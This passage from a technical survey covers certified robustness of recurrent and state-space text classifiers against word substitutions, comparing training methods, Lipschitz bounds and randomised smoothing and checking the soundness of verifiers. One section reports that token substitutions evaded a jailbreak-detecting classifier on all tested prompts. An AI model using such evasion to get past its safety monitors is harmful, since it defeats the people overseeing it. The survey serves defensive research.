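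On IMDB, ARC trained bidirectional LSTMs against at most one or two synonym substitutions, while Jia and colleagues' method trains against any number. ASCC, an adversarial training method, also trains against any number, but it searches for a harmful mixture of the synonyms' vectors instead of computing a guaranteed bound.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 substitution | Exactly robust, 1 | Certified, 2 substitutions | Exactly robust, 2 |
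|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC, trained for 1 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 82.6% | – | – |
| ARC, trained for 2 | 86.3% | – | – | 71.0% | 78.2% |

ARC trained its networks against an attacker limited to one or two word substitutions. Their clean accuracy was about 10 points higher than with Jia and colleagues' method, but they were not trained against larger numbers of substitutions. The ASCC network received no certificates, but it was the most robust of the three against two substitutions. It might have done even better if its word vectors had been adjusted during training, as ASCC normally does, instead of being kept fixed for this comparison.

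Certification also depends on how well the verifier matches the training. On 100 SST-2 sentences with up to three substitutions each, ARC certified 67% for an LSTM trained with ARC but 5% for an ordinary LSTM. POPQORN certified 22% for the ARC-trained network and 28% for the ordinary one. It was therefore the better verifier on the ordinary network, even though it had to certify a whole norm ball instead of the list of synonyms. On the ARC-trained network, POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences, so its 22% may understate what linear bounds can do. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

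Training worked less well for Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree. On a version of the task with five labels, ARC's networks were actually robust on 38% to 42% of sentences, but ARC could certify only 17% to 31%. Clean accuracy fell from 50.3% to about 46%. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni searched weights between 0.05 and 0.10 for the worst-case loss in these networks, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the LSTMs. A smaller weight makes training favor tight bounds less, which may explain part of the gap between actual and certified robustness.

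### How much Cert-RNN's tighter bounds add

Du and colleagues tried their own proposal only on vanilla RNNs. They trained a network with 32 hidden units on each of three text datasets, once with IBP and once with Cert-RNN's zonotopes. They then used Cert-RNN to compute mean ℓ∞ radii on 500 test examples from each dataset, for an attacker who changes one word's embedding.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IBP training | Cert-RNN training | Share of the gain beyond IBP |
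|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.0207 | 0.0219 | 0.0224 | 29% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0332 | 0.0428 | 0.0436 | 8% |
| Malicious web addresses | 0.0361 | 0.0702 | 0.0730 | 8% |

Cert-RNN training doubled the mean radius on malicious web addresses, but IBP alone accounts for 92% of the increase. On Rotten Tomatoes, Cert-RNN training increased the radius by 0.0017, of which IBP accounts for 0.0012. IBP's share is smaller there only because the total increase is so small.

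Du and colleagues attribute the extra gain to tighter bounds on the tanh function. But their networks' clean accuracy is one percentage point lower than that of the IBP networks on every dataset (79% against 80%, 90% against 91%, and 91% against 92%). Giving the worst-case loss more weight usually has the same effect, lowering accuracy and increasing the radius. Cert-RNN's radii are only 2% to 4% larger, so an IBP network tuned to lose one more point of accuracy might match or exceed them. Testing this would require training networks with both methods over a range of weights and comparing those with equal clean accuracy.

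The measurement also favours Cert-RNN training, because Cert-RNN computed all the radii. ARC and POPQORN's opposite rankings on two LSTMs show how much the choice of verifier can matter. A fairer test would certify every network with several verifiers and take the largest radius for each input.

For toxic comments, IBP raises the radius by 29% in the table but appears to double it in a separate comparison of defences, where Du and colleagues report 0.0205 for the ordinary network and 0.0416 for the IBP network. The plots that accompany this comparison mark medians, so its figures, which are smaller than the table's, may be medians and the table's may be means. If so, some comments with large radii raise the ordinary network's mean, and IBP mainly helped the comments with small radii.

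Du and colleagues also trained an LSTM on handwritten digits with IBP, reaching 98% accuracy, but they did not train one with Cert-RNN's bounds. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RNN-Guard, later tried training with those bounds on Rotten Tomatoes. One epoch for a 32-unit LSTM took 14,393 seconds, about four hours, compared with 9.4 seconds for ordinary training. The 64-unit LSTM and all the gated networks on the larger Yelp dataset ran out of time or memory.

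### Training against changes to every word

RNN-Guard trains with InterZono's bounds and lets the attacker change every word's embedding at once. In both training and testing, Zhang and colleagues limited the change to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 for Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews and 0.05 for toxic comments. The table shows results for the networks with 32 hidden units.

| Dataset and network | Clean, ordinary | Certified, ordinary | Clean, RNN-Guard | Certified, RNN-Guard | Seconds per epoch, ordinary | Seconds per epoch, RNN-Guard |
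|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, vanilla RNN | 75.00% | 0.00% | 67.58% | 65.29% | 3.7 | 40.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 75.24% | 0.41% | 73.94% | 65.29% | 9.4 | 3,486.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU | 75.46% | 0.00% | 73.72% | 64.58% | 8.0 | 2,334.3 |
| Toxic comments, vanilla RNN | 88.24% | 0.31% | 87.07% | 76.41% | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 79.83% | 0.00% | 72.39% | 66.39% | 140.1 | 45,925.8 |
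| Yelp, GRU | 79.13% | 0.00% | 71.34% | 66.93% | 120.1 | 33,451.4 |

Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points for the Rotten Tomatoes LSTM, but by more than 7 points for both Yelp networks and the Rotten Tomatoes vanilla RNN. Training time rose by a factor of about 11 for the vanilla RNNs and 280 to 370 for the gated networks. One epoch of the Yelp LSTM took almost 13 hours. To save memory, the gated networks used word vectors with 50 coordinates instead of 300, so the results do not cleanly compare the cell types.

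Zhang and colleagues compare RNN-Guard with ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training, and training with POPQORN's and Cert-RNN's bounds. On the Rotten Tomatoes LSTM, none of the alternatives exceeded 1% certified accuracy. But the networks trained with POPQORN's and Cert-RNN's bounds were trained against changes to a single word, while the test allowed changes to all the words, so the comparison varies both the perturbation set and the type of bound.

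The baselines do not include IBP training against changes to every word, so the results do not show whether InterZono trains better networks than plain boxes do. This matters because boxes often train better networks than tighter bounds do, and in far less time. If box training took two to four times as long as ordinary training, as it did for Jia and colleagues, an epoch on the Rotten Tomatoes LSTM would take roughly 20 to 40 seconds instead of nearly an hour.

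Jia and colleagues' method already puts a separate box around every word, so it would have provided this baseline with little change. For the same reason, RNN-Guard was not the first certified training method against attacks on several words, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first.

Surprisingly, adversarial training can make a small network fairly easy to certify without any bounds in its loss. A vanilla RNN with 32 hidden units, trained on examples from PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient, had a certified accuracy of 49.82% on Rotten Tomatoes. With 64 units, its certified accuracy was only 9.04%.

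### An attack that contradicts the certificates

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the trained networks. Certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack. In RNN-Guard's results, it does not exceed accuracy under PGD, but it does exceed accuracy under a stronger attack that automatically searches over attack algorithms and loss functions.

| RNN-Guard network | Certified | Correct under PGD | Correct under the automated attack |
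|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, vanilla RNN-32 | 65.29% | 65.68% | 61.37% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM-32 | 65.29% | 67.61% | 56.80% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, GRU-32 | 64.58% | 67.14% | 57.94% |
| Toxic comments, vanilla RNN-32 | 76.41% | 78.55% | 36.56% |
| Toxic comments, vanilla RNN-64 | 78.48% | 81.13% | 42.96% |

The three other Rotten Tomatoes networks, which have 64 hidden units, show the same conflict. For the LSTM in the table, at least 8.5% of the test reviews (about 400) must be both certified and successfully attacked. For the smaller toxic-comment network, the overlap is at least 39.9%. Zhang and colleagues cite the automated attack as further support for RNN-Guard because its networks did better than the others, but the certified and attacked figures cannot both be correct for the same inputs and perturbation set.

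The automated attack may have made changes larger than the stated limit or run on different data. Zhang and colleagues say the other settings were unchanged, but they had adapted the attack software to their inputs, which could have introduced a mismatch. Alternatively, the verifier may have an error. The misprinted formula for InterZono's box after a tanh could be the cause if the program contained the same mistake. Errors in the planes for gate products cannot explain the vanilla RNN results, because a vanilla RNN has no gates.

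The conflict also appears without RNN-Guard training. The PGD-trained vanilla RNN had a certified accuracy of 49.82% but classified only 29.54% of reviews correctly under the automated attack. Checking a few of the attack's successful inputs would probably resolve the conflict. If one lies within the permitted distance of a certified review and changes the prediction, that review's certificate is false. Until someone checks, RNN-Guard's 65% is weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues' 63%, which is consistent with the attack they ran.

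### Slow channels and long contexts

For state-space models, an accurate certificate on the training documents may not reveal a problem with longer inputs. Xie and Alanwar found this problem in Mamba and minGRU, where slowing a channel lowers the worst-case loss on short documents. In the earlier example with decay $a=0.99999$, the radius grows from 0.0005 after 512 words to 0.063 after 100,000.

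Slowing the channel doesn't make it more reliable. With a constant clean contribution $g$, the clean value after $n$ words is $(1-a^n)\,g$. This value shrinks by the same factor as the radius, so the ratio of signal to uncertainty stays the same. A very slow channel contributes almost nothing on short documents. In a long context its contribution grows, and the rest of the network then receives values that did not occur in training.

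The S4D-type layer that Xie and Alanwar tested avoids the blind spot only because of how it converts a continuous-time equation into steps. If it used zero-order hold, a common method that treats the input as constant between steps, the contribution would include a factor of $1-a$, and the blind spot would return.

Their remedy is to compute the worst-case loss from the certificate that covers any number of copies of a context. In the example with $g=1$, the centre of the channel's box moves from 0 to 1 as the context grows, and a radius of 0.1 covers the attacker's changes throughout. The enclosing box is therefore [−0.1, 1.1] for every decay below 1. Slowing the channel no longer lowers the loss, so training has to make the output depend less on that channel or change how the channel responds to words.

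When trained with this loss from the start, small minGRU-type models kept clean accuracy above 80% on every run. The share of documents certified for every number of copies was within a few percentage points of the share certified for the document alone. After ordinary training, almost no documents were certified for every number of copies.

Mamba was less reliable. A gentler training schedule kept most certificates without the new loss, but only for the infinite-context limit. When Xie and Alanwar trained Mamba with the certificate for every number of copies, clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. The experiments used small models on one task and don't show whether better tuning would fix Mamba or whether larger models would behave the same way.

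Another way to control slow channels is to cap their time constant, the number of tokens over which a channel loses about 63% of its content. The minGRU-type models kept their certificates with or without a cap. With a cap of 512 tokens, however, the influence of earlier copies mostly fades, so the certificate for every number of copies guarantees little more than a certificate for one.

The cap also limits how long a model can retain information. After 4,096 tokens, a channel with a time constant of 512 retains about $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, of its earlier content. Xie and Alanwar detected no trace of the document in their minGRU-type models at that distance. This loss is acceptable for a classifier that reads a review last, but it prevents a model from using information from the beginning of a long text.

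On a separate task that required memory, only one setting kept the certificates and stayed within 5 points of plain IBP training's memory performance. It capped the time constant at twice the distance over which the model had to remember. Over that distance, a channel at the cap retains about 61% ($e^{-1/2}$) of its content. Choosing such a cap requires knowing in advance how far back the relevant information can be.

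## Guarantees from the architecture or from added noise

A cap on how long a channel retains information also limits how much an early word can affect the prediction. Some researchers build the whole guarantee from such limits. They design a network whose output can change only by a bounded amount for a given change in the input, so a certificate doesn't require relaxing each gate. Others keep the architecture unchanged, run the network on many noisy copies of the input, and use the most common prediction.

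### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of all the network's logits. It is $L$-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The difference between two logits is the dot product of $F(x)$ with a vector that contains a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so an input change δ can alter the difference by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. If the top label leads by a margin $m$, the certified radius is

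$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the formula for every ℓp norm, replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/q}$. Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes only one forward pass.

In the two-unit network from Cert-RNN, the input matrix stretches a change by a factor of at most 2.288, and tanh never increases a difference. The clean margin of 2.959 therefore gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.914. The relaxations certify a larger radius, 1, with a lead of 1.930. The nearest change that flips the prediction has length about 2.21. The Lipschitz bound is loose because it uses tanh's steepest slope, 1, everywhere, while the slopes at the clean input are only 0.07 and 0.01.

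Multiplying the constants of all the layers usually gives a very large $L$ for an ordinarily trained network. Brau and colleagues explain that useful certificates require both a network built to have a known constant and training that produces large margins.

The constant must also be a proven upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in an existing certifier that made it compute far too small a constant for some networks. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in a digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images after the certifier had approved them. Even without bugs, power iteration, a common way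 to estimate the most a matrix can stretch a vector, can stop below the true value.

Tobler and colleagues use a separate constant for each pair of labels. To compute it, they multiply the constants of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows in the last matrix. This is never worse than using $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the whole matrix, and is much better when the two rows are similar.

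### Changes that fade over time

A recurrent update contracts by a factor $\rho<1$ if any two states that read the same frame end up at most ρ times as far apart. Suppose also that changing the frame by $\delta_t$ moves the new state by at most $\beta\|\delta_t\|$. The distance $d_t$ between the clean and the perturbed state then satisfies

$$d_t\le\rho\,d_{t-1}+\beta\|\delta_t\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_T\le\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho^{\,T-t}\|\delta_t\| .$$

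The effect of a change at time $t$ has shrunk by a factor of $\rho^{T-t}$ by the end. If every frame may change by ε, the total is at most

$$\beta\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1})\le\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{1-\rho},$$

which is $1/(1-\rho)$ times the bound for changing only the last frame. If the frames share an ℓ2 budget of ε, the total is at most $\beta\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Neither limit depends on the length of the sequence.

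For a vanilla RNN, ρ can be the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix (the most it can stretch a vector in ℓ2) and β that of the input matrix. Suppose ρ = 0.9, β = 1, the margin is 1, and the output rows for the top two labels differ by a vector of length $\sqrt2$. The certified radius is then 0.71 for a change to the last frame, 7.2 for a change 22 steps earlier, and 0.071 per frame when every frame may change.

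For the rotating network whose boxes grew without limit, this calculation is the same as following a disk.

Like a capped time constant, contraction limits memory. For a tenth of a difference to remain after 500 words, ρ must be at least 0.9954, which raises $1/(1-\rho)$ to about 218. The radius for changes to every word shrinks accordingly.

Contraction alone is a form of stability. It ensures that the network forgets old differences, but a certificate also needs β, the effect of a new change. This matters for Mamba, whose decays depend on the input. If $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+u_t$ and primes mark the perturbed run, then

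$$|h_t-h_t'|\le a_t|h_{t-1}-h_{t-1}'|+|a_t-a_t'|\,|h_{t-1}'|+|u_t-u_t'| .$$

Decays below 1 control only the first term. The other terms depend on how large the state can become and how much the decay and the new contribution change when a word changes.

### Recurrent models with a prescribed bound

Control engineers have developed several recurrent models that satisfy such limits whatever their weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train them without breaking the guarantee. In the recurrent equilibrium network of Revay and colleagues, for example, each update solves an equation for the output of the nonlinear layer. In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) note that these networks have both a contracting state and a finite ℓ2 gain.

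An ℓ2 gain of γ means that $\|f(u)\|_2\le\gamma\|u\|_2$ for every input sequence $u$. This bounds the size of the output, not the difference between two outputs, so it doesn't certify a classifier by itself. For example, the function $u\sin(100u)$ never exceeds $|u|$ in size, but near $u=1$ it can change about 100 times as fast as $u$.

L2RU, the state-space model that Massai and colleagues propose, can provide more than its stated gain guarantee. Each layer passes its input through a linear recurrence with gain $\gamma_i$ and a nonlinearity with Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$, then adds the original input back. The model rescales its final matrix so that the product

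$$\|H\|\,\|E\|\prod_i(1+\gamma_i\zeta_i)$$

equals the chosen bound, where $E$ and $H$ are the first and last matrices. For a linear system, the gain also bounds differences, so the same product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole model. A classifier that reads the final output could therefore use the margin formula.

The resulting radius bounds the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to the whole sequence, so if all $T$ frames may change, the radius per frame falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

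Massai and colleagues compared two ways to build the linear recurrence. One can represent almost every square system that satisfies the bound, but its matrix is dense, so the steps must be computed in order. The other uses a diagonal matrix, which allows parallel computation but excludes some systems that satisfy the bound. They trained both to imitate a linear system with a gain of 3. Once the permitted gain was moderately above 3, the dense version recovered the correct gain, while the diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 and its errors were larger.

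*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) bounds differences directly and avoids some of the loss from multiplying layer constants. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together never increase a distance. *LipSSM* measures the signal between layers in a weighted norm that both layers share. In this example, weights of 1/4 and 4 on the squared coordinates give the correct constant of 1.

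To enforce the bound, LipSSM builds its matrices from

$$M=(I+K+Y)^{-1}(I-K-Y),$$

where $K=-K^\top$ and $Y$ has no negative eigenvalues. The norm of $M$ never exceeds 1, whatever values training chooses. With a single number and $K=0$, for example, the formula is $(1-y)/(1+y)$, which lies between −1 and 1 for every $y\ge0$.

L2RU and LipSSM were developed for signal processing and control, and their papers test them on system identification, learning to imitate a dynamical system from its inputs and outputs. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses L2RU as a controller with a stability guarantee. None of this work shows how many text or speech inputs could be certified for such a model. Work on Lipschitz image classifiers is much more advanced. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of parameters and reports better clean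 and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four datasets, including ImageNet.

### A contraction penalty for a text classifier

One small state-space classifier does have published certificates. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trains a linear model with the update $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bu_t$ to recognise toxic comments. The attacker may change every coordinate of every word embedding by up to ε. Training penalises the matrix $A$ if the absolute values in any row add up to more than 1. When every row sum is below 1, the box around the state has a finite limit of at most

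$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|B\|_\infty}{1-\|A\|_\infty},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum.

The model has eight state variables and reads up to 64 words. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that it certified.

| ε | Ordinary training, largest row sum 1.091 | With the penalty, largest row sum 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| 0.0005 | 9.7% | 36.9% |
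| 0.001 | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| 0.002 | 0.0% | 12.7% |

The limit for infinitely long inputs is of little use here, because $1/(1-0.999)$ is 1,000. The penalty helps mainly within the 64 steps, where the sum $1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{63}$ is about 62 for a row sum of 0.999 and 2,900 for 1.091. The radii are also tiny. A perturbation of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it.

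Thapliyal describes a row sum of 1 as the exact threshold for certification, but this is wrong. The rotating matrix has row sums of 1.2, yet its true states stay bounded. For a linear model, one can also calculate the exact range of the score without boxes. Ignoring the direct effect of the last word on the output, its half-width is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|CA^{T-t}B\|_1,$$

where $C$ is the output matrix. This formula keeps the cancellations that boxes lose, so some comments that the ordinary model failed to certify may still have been robust. The paper also gives conflicting results for that model at ε = 0.0001: its certified share drops to zero by 32 words in one test but is 42.1% at 64 words in another.

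Thapliyal then applies the contraction penalty to a larger, two-layer state-space model that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers from a language model. The certificates don't extend to this model. Despite the penalty, an attacker with access to the model's weights replaced tokens and evaded detection on all 30 direct requests tested.

A linear classifier on the average token embedding detected harmful prompts better on all three benchmarks. It is also easy to certify, although Thapliyal claims that it can't be certified. If every embedding coordinate moves by at most ε, so does every coordinate of the average, and the score changes by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector.

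### Growth bound matrices

A single Lipschitz constant treats all directions alike. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, instead bound the effect of each input coordinate on each output. The entries of a growth bound matrix $M$ satisfy

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le M_{ij}\quad\text{for every permitted }x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_jM_{ij}|\delta_j| .$$

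Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss. For an LSTM, interval arithmetic bounds the derivatives. For S4, a linear state-space layer, the entries are the absolute values of $CB+D$ for the current word and $CA$ for the previous state, where $D$ carries the word directly to the output.

Bouri and Saoud also say that the largest entry of $M$ is a Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞. The correct constant is the largest row sum. For $F(x)=x_1+x_2$, both entries of $M$ are 1, but increasing both coordinates by ε raises the output by 2ε.

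The inequality could support a certificate if $M$ covered the whole network. But in their experiments with bidirectional LSTMs, Bouri and Saoud compute $M$ only for the last cell in each direction and treat the previous state as another input. The bound therefore doesn't account for the effect of a changed word in the middle of a review through all the later steps. For S4, a change $k$ steps earlier has the coefficient $CA^kB$, which the penalty doesn't include.

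The reported 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB film reviews is accuracy under an attack called PSO. Two other attacks reduced the same LSTM's accuracy to 76.8% and 77.8%. These are still good results for an empirical defence. An ordinary LSTM fell below 2% under all three attacks, and one trained with IBP kept about 67.6%. The LSTM trained with the penalty had a clean accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 77.6% for IBP, and took 25 seconds per epoch instead of almost five minutes. S4 models trained with the penalty did less well, with 42.6% to 52.6% accuracy under attack.

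Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Their bound adds a quadratic term to the growth bound:

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_jM_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

The first sum is already a valid bound, so adding another nonnegative term can only loosen it. Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual gradient at the clean input instead of the largest possible one. For tanh at −2, where the slope is 0.071, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.008. The growth bound gives 0.100, the new bound gives 0.104, and the new bound with the actual gradient gives 0.011.

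The method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. It doesn't help with a linear recurrence, whose second derivatives are zero.

Its reported gains over growth bound matrices are also doubtful. Bouri and colleagues test attacks only on inputs the network already classifies correctly, whereas the earlier paper describes using randomly sampled test inputs. This explains how an LSTM with 66.4% clean accuracy on Yahoo questions could score 89.8% under attack. Multiplying each such score by clean accuracy gives a fairer estimate.

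| LSTM, dataset and attack | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT × clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| IMDB, genetic | 77.8% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| IMDB, PSO | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, PWWS | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |
| Yahoo, genetic | 67.0% | 87.5% | 58.1% |
| Yahoo, PSO | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

If the earlier figures do cover all sampled inputs, the second-order penalty made the LSTM worse in every case.

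### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability at least $p>1/2$ under the noise, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

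where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.2816\approx0.32$.

The proof uses the worst possible network with the same probability $p$. That network assigns the top label on one side of a flat boundary that lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input. Moving the input a distance $r$ straight toward the boundary lowers the label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at the certified radius. For any other network with the same $p$, the probability falls no faster.

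The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the program estimates a lower confidence bound from samples. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, 1,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 certify 0.95. Each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of relying on an estimate of $p$ that is too high.

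The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so the deployed system has to use the vote too. Brau and colleagues say the method's two main drawbacks are that it takes a lot of computation and that its guarantee is probabilistic.

For recurrent networks, the main advantage is that no bounds accumulate over time. The same formula works for LSTMs, bidirectional networks and models with attention. But the radius again limits the ℓ2 norm of the change to the whole sequence. If every word may change by the same amount, a radius of 0.32 allows 0.068 per word in a 22-word review and 0.014 per word in a 500-word review.

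These radii are small compared with the distance between synonyms. Bouri and Saoud allow substitutes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 in the embedding space. A radius of 0.32 doesn't cover even one replacement at that distance, while a radius of 0.95 covers three but not four. A larger σ can increase the radius, but the added noise also makes the words harder to recognise.

### Masking and substituting words at random

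Smoothing can also replace words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) draws each replacement from a set of words near the original. Suppose the sets for a word and the attacker's substitute have the same size and share a fraction $q$ of their members. The substitution then leaves a fraction $q$ of the random copies equally likely, so any label's probability changes by at most $1-q$. If the attacker substitutes several words, the limit is $1-\prod_j q_j$, where $q_j$ is the shared fraction for the $j$-th substituted word.

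For example, suppose three replaced words each have an overlap of 0.9. Each label's probability can then change by at most $1-0.9^3=0.271$. With two labels, the top label is certain to stay on top if its probability starts above 77.1%. At this overlap, the guarantee covers at most six replacements, even if the vote starts out unanimous.

Larger sets overlap more. If two synonyms have identical sets, replacing one with the other changes nothing. However, giving every pair of synonyms identical sets would merge "good" with "terrible", as in Jia and colleagues' analysis.

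Random masking, the approach of RanMASK, doesn't need a synonym list. It hides most of the words in each copy, so many copies contain none of the attacker's changes. If a 22-word review keeps four random words and the attacker replaces two, the share of unaffected copies is

$$\binom{20}{4}\Big/\binom{22}{4}\approx0.662 .$$

With two labels, this simple bound certifies the vote if the top label's probability exceeds $0.5+0.338=0.838$. For three replacements the probability must exceed 0.970, and for four the bound can't certify even a unanimous vote. The guarantee covers any replacement words, but the network has to recognise the sentiment from only four words of the review.

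A model certified against one set of changes may still be vulnerable to an attack that makes others. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, SAFER applied to the language model BERT had 93.5% clean accuracy but only 9.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Under the same attack, RanMASK had 22.0% accuracy, and Text-CRS, a later smoothing method for several kinds of text edit, had 84.4%. TextFooler may use words outside SAFER's lists or change more words than a RanMASK certificate covers.

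### Choosing a route

Certified training works best when the perturbation fits the shapes used in its bounds, such as a box around each word's synonyms. Lipschitz networks and Gaussian smoothing are a more natural choice when the limit is on the total ℓ2 change to a signal.

| | Lipschitz or contracting network | Randomised smoothing | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | Usually ℓ2, for each frame or shared | Shared ℓ2 budget, or a limited number of word changes | ℓ∞ boxes and synonym lists; other norms with suitable bounds |
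| Longer sequences | Contraction gives a fixed limit but reduces memory | Per-frame ℓ2 radius falls as $1/\sqrt T$ | Boxes often fail on gated cells |
| Accuracy | Depends on how much memory and sensitivity the task needs | Depends on how well the network classifies altered inputs | LSTMs lost about 1 to 20 points of clean accuracy |
| Guarantee | Certain if the constant is a proven bound | Holds with a chosen confidence, for the vote only | Certain if the verifier is sound |
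| Work per certificate | One run | Often thousands of runs | About two runs with boxes, many more with tighter bounds |

The accuracy row doesn't show which method is best, because the experiments use different tasks and attackers. A useful comparison would train the same LSTM on the same speech recordings with all three methods, use the same ℓ2 budget for the whole recording, and count the correct predictions each method certifies.

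## Checking a claimed provable defence

Comparing defences in this way only makes sense if the certificates are correct. Errors in a verifier are easy to overlook, because bounds that are wrongly too narrow certify more inputs and so make a defence look better. Five checks catch most of the problems:

1. Run the network on the clean input and on sampled and attacked inputs, and confirm that every output lies inside the bounds. This catches wrong formulas and programming errors.
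2. Enlarge the perturbation set and confirm that the radius does not grow. This catches copying errors and mismatched experiments.
3. Account for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network. This catches proofs that hold for real numbers but not on a computer.
4. Compare networks on the same inputs, scale, perturbation set and verifier. This catches gains that come from the measurement.
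5. Work out which real inputs the perturbation set contains. This catches valid certificates that cover no plausible attack.

### Outputs that must lie inside the bounds

As printed, Cert-RNN's two-unit example fails the first check. Du and colleagues give the second score a range of [0.9879, 1.3697], but its value on the clean input is $1+\tanh(3)\approx1.995$. As noted earlier, the printed calculation omits the offset of the line halfway between the two tanh bounds. The corrected ranges still certify the label.

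Testing only the first score would have missed the mistake, because its printed range contains every value the score can take. The second score always lies between 1.762 and 2.000, so any permitted input would have exposed the mistake. It is best to test every score, and every hidden unit at every time step, because later operations can hide an earlier mistake.

In this example, the error only weakens the certificate, reducing the guaranteed lead from 1.762 to 0.719. In another network, it could produce a false certificate. Suppose the predicted label has a constant score of 0.997 and its rival's score is $\tanh(v_2)$, where $v_2$ is 3 on the clean input and can range from 1 to 5. The rival's score starts at 0.995 and can reach 0.9999, which flips the prediction. Without the offset, the verifier would calculate the rival's maximum score as 0.370 and wrongly certify the input.

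The paper's general formula for the output zonotope omits the offset too, but the program may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote Cert-RNN, include the offset when they write out Cert-RNN's tanh step. Running the check on the program would show whether it is correct.

Testing a claimed bound with random samples catches only large errors. A 22-word review with 100 coordinates per word has 2,200 coordinates. If the score is simply their sum and each can change by up to ε, the score can change by at most 2,200ε. Random changes mostly cancel, so the change in the score has a standard deviation of about 27ε, and even a million samples would rarely produce one above 140ε. A claimed bound of 1,000ε would therefore pass, although it is less than half the true worst case. An attack that follows the gradient finds the worst case immediately in this example, so the check needs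 attacks as well as random samples.

For harder networks, a failed attack doesn't show whether the network is robust. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test cases with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and revealed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023. The yearly verification contest used the benchmark in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance had a counterexample, so a "safe" verdict probably meant a bug. The 2026 version described by Ladner and colleagues adds a residual network but still has no recurrent one.

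Small recurrent test cases are easy to build. For the two-frame network used earlier to distinguish one-frame from all-frame attacks, we know the correct answer for each type of attack, so a verifier is wrong if it certifies the network against changes of up to 1 in both frames.

The final comparison and the radius search also need testing. Tobler and colleagues found that an existing certifier approved, at every radius, any output with equal scores for all classes. Using gradient search, they found inputs that produce such outputs for all three of their image classifiers.

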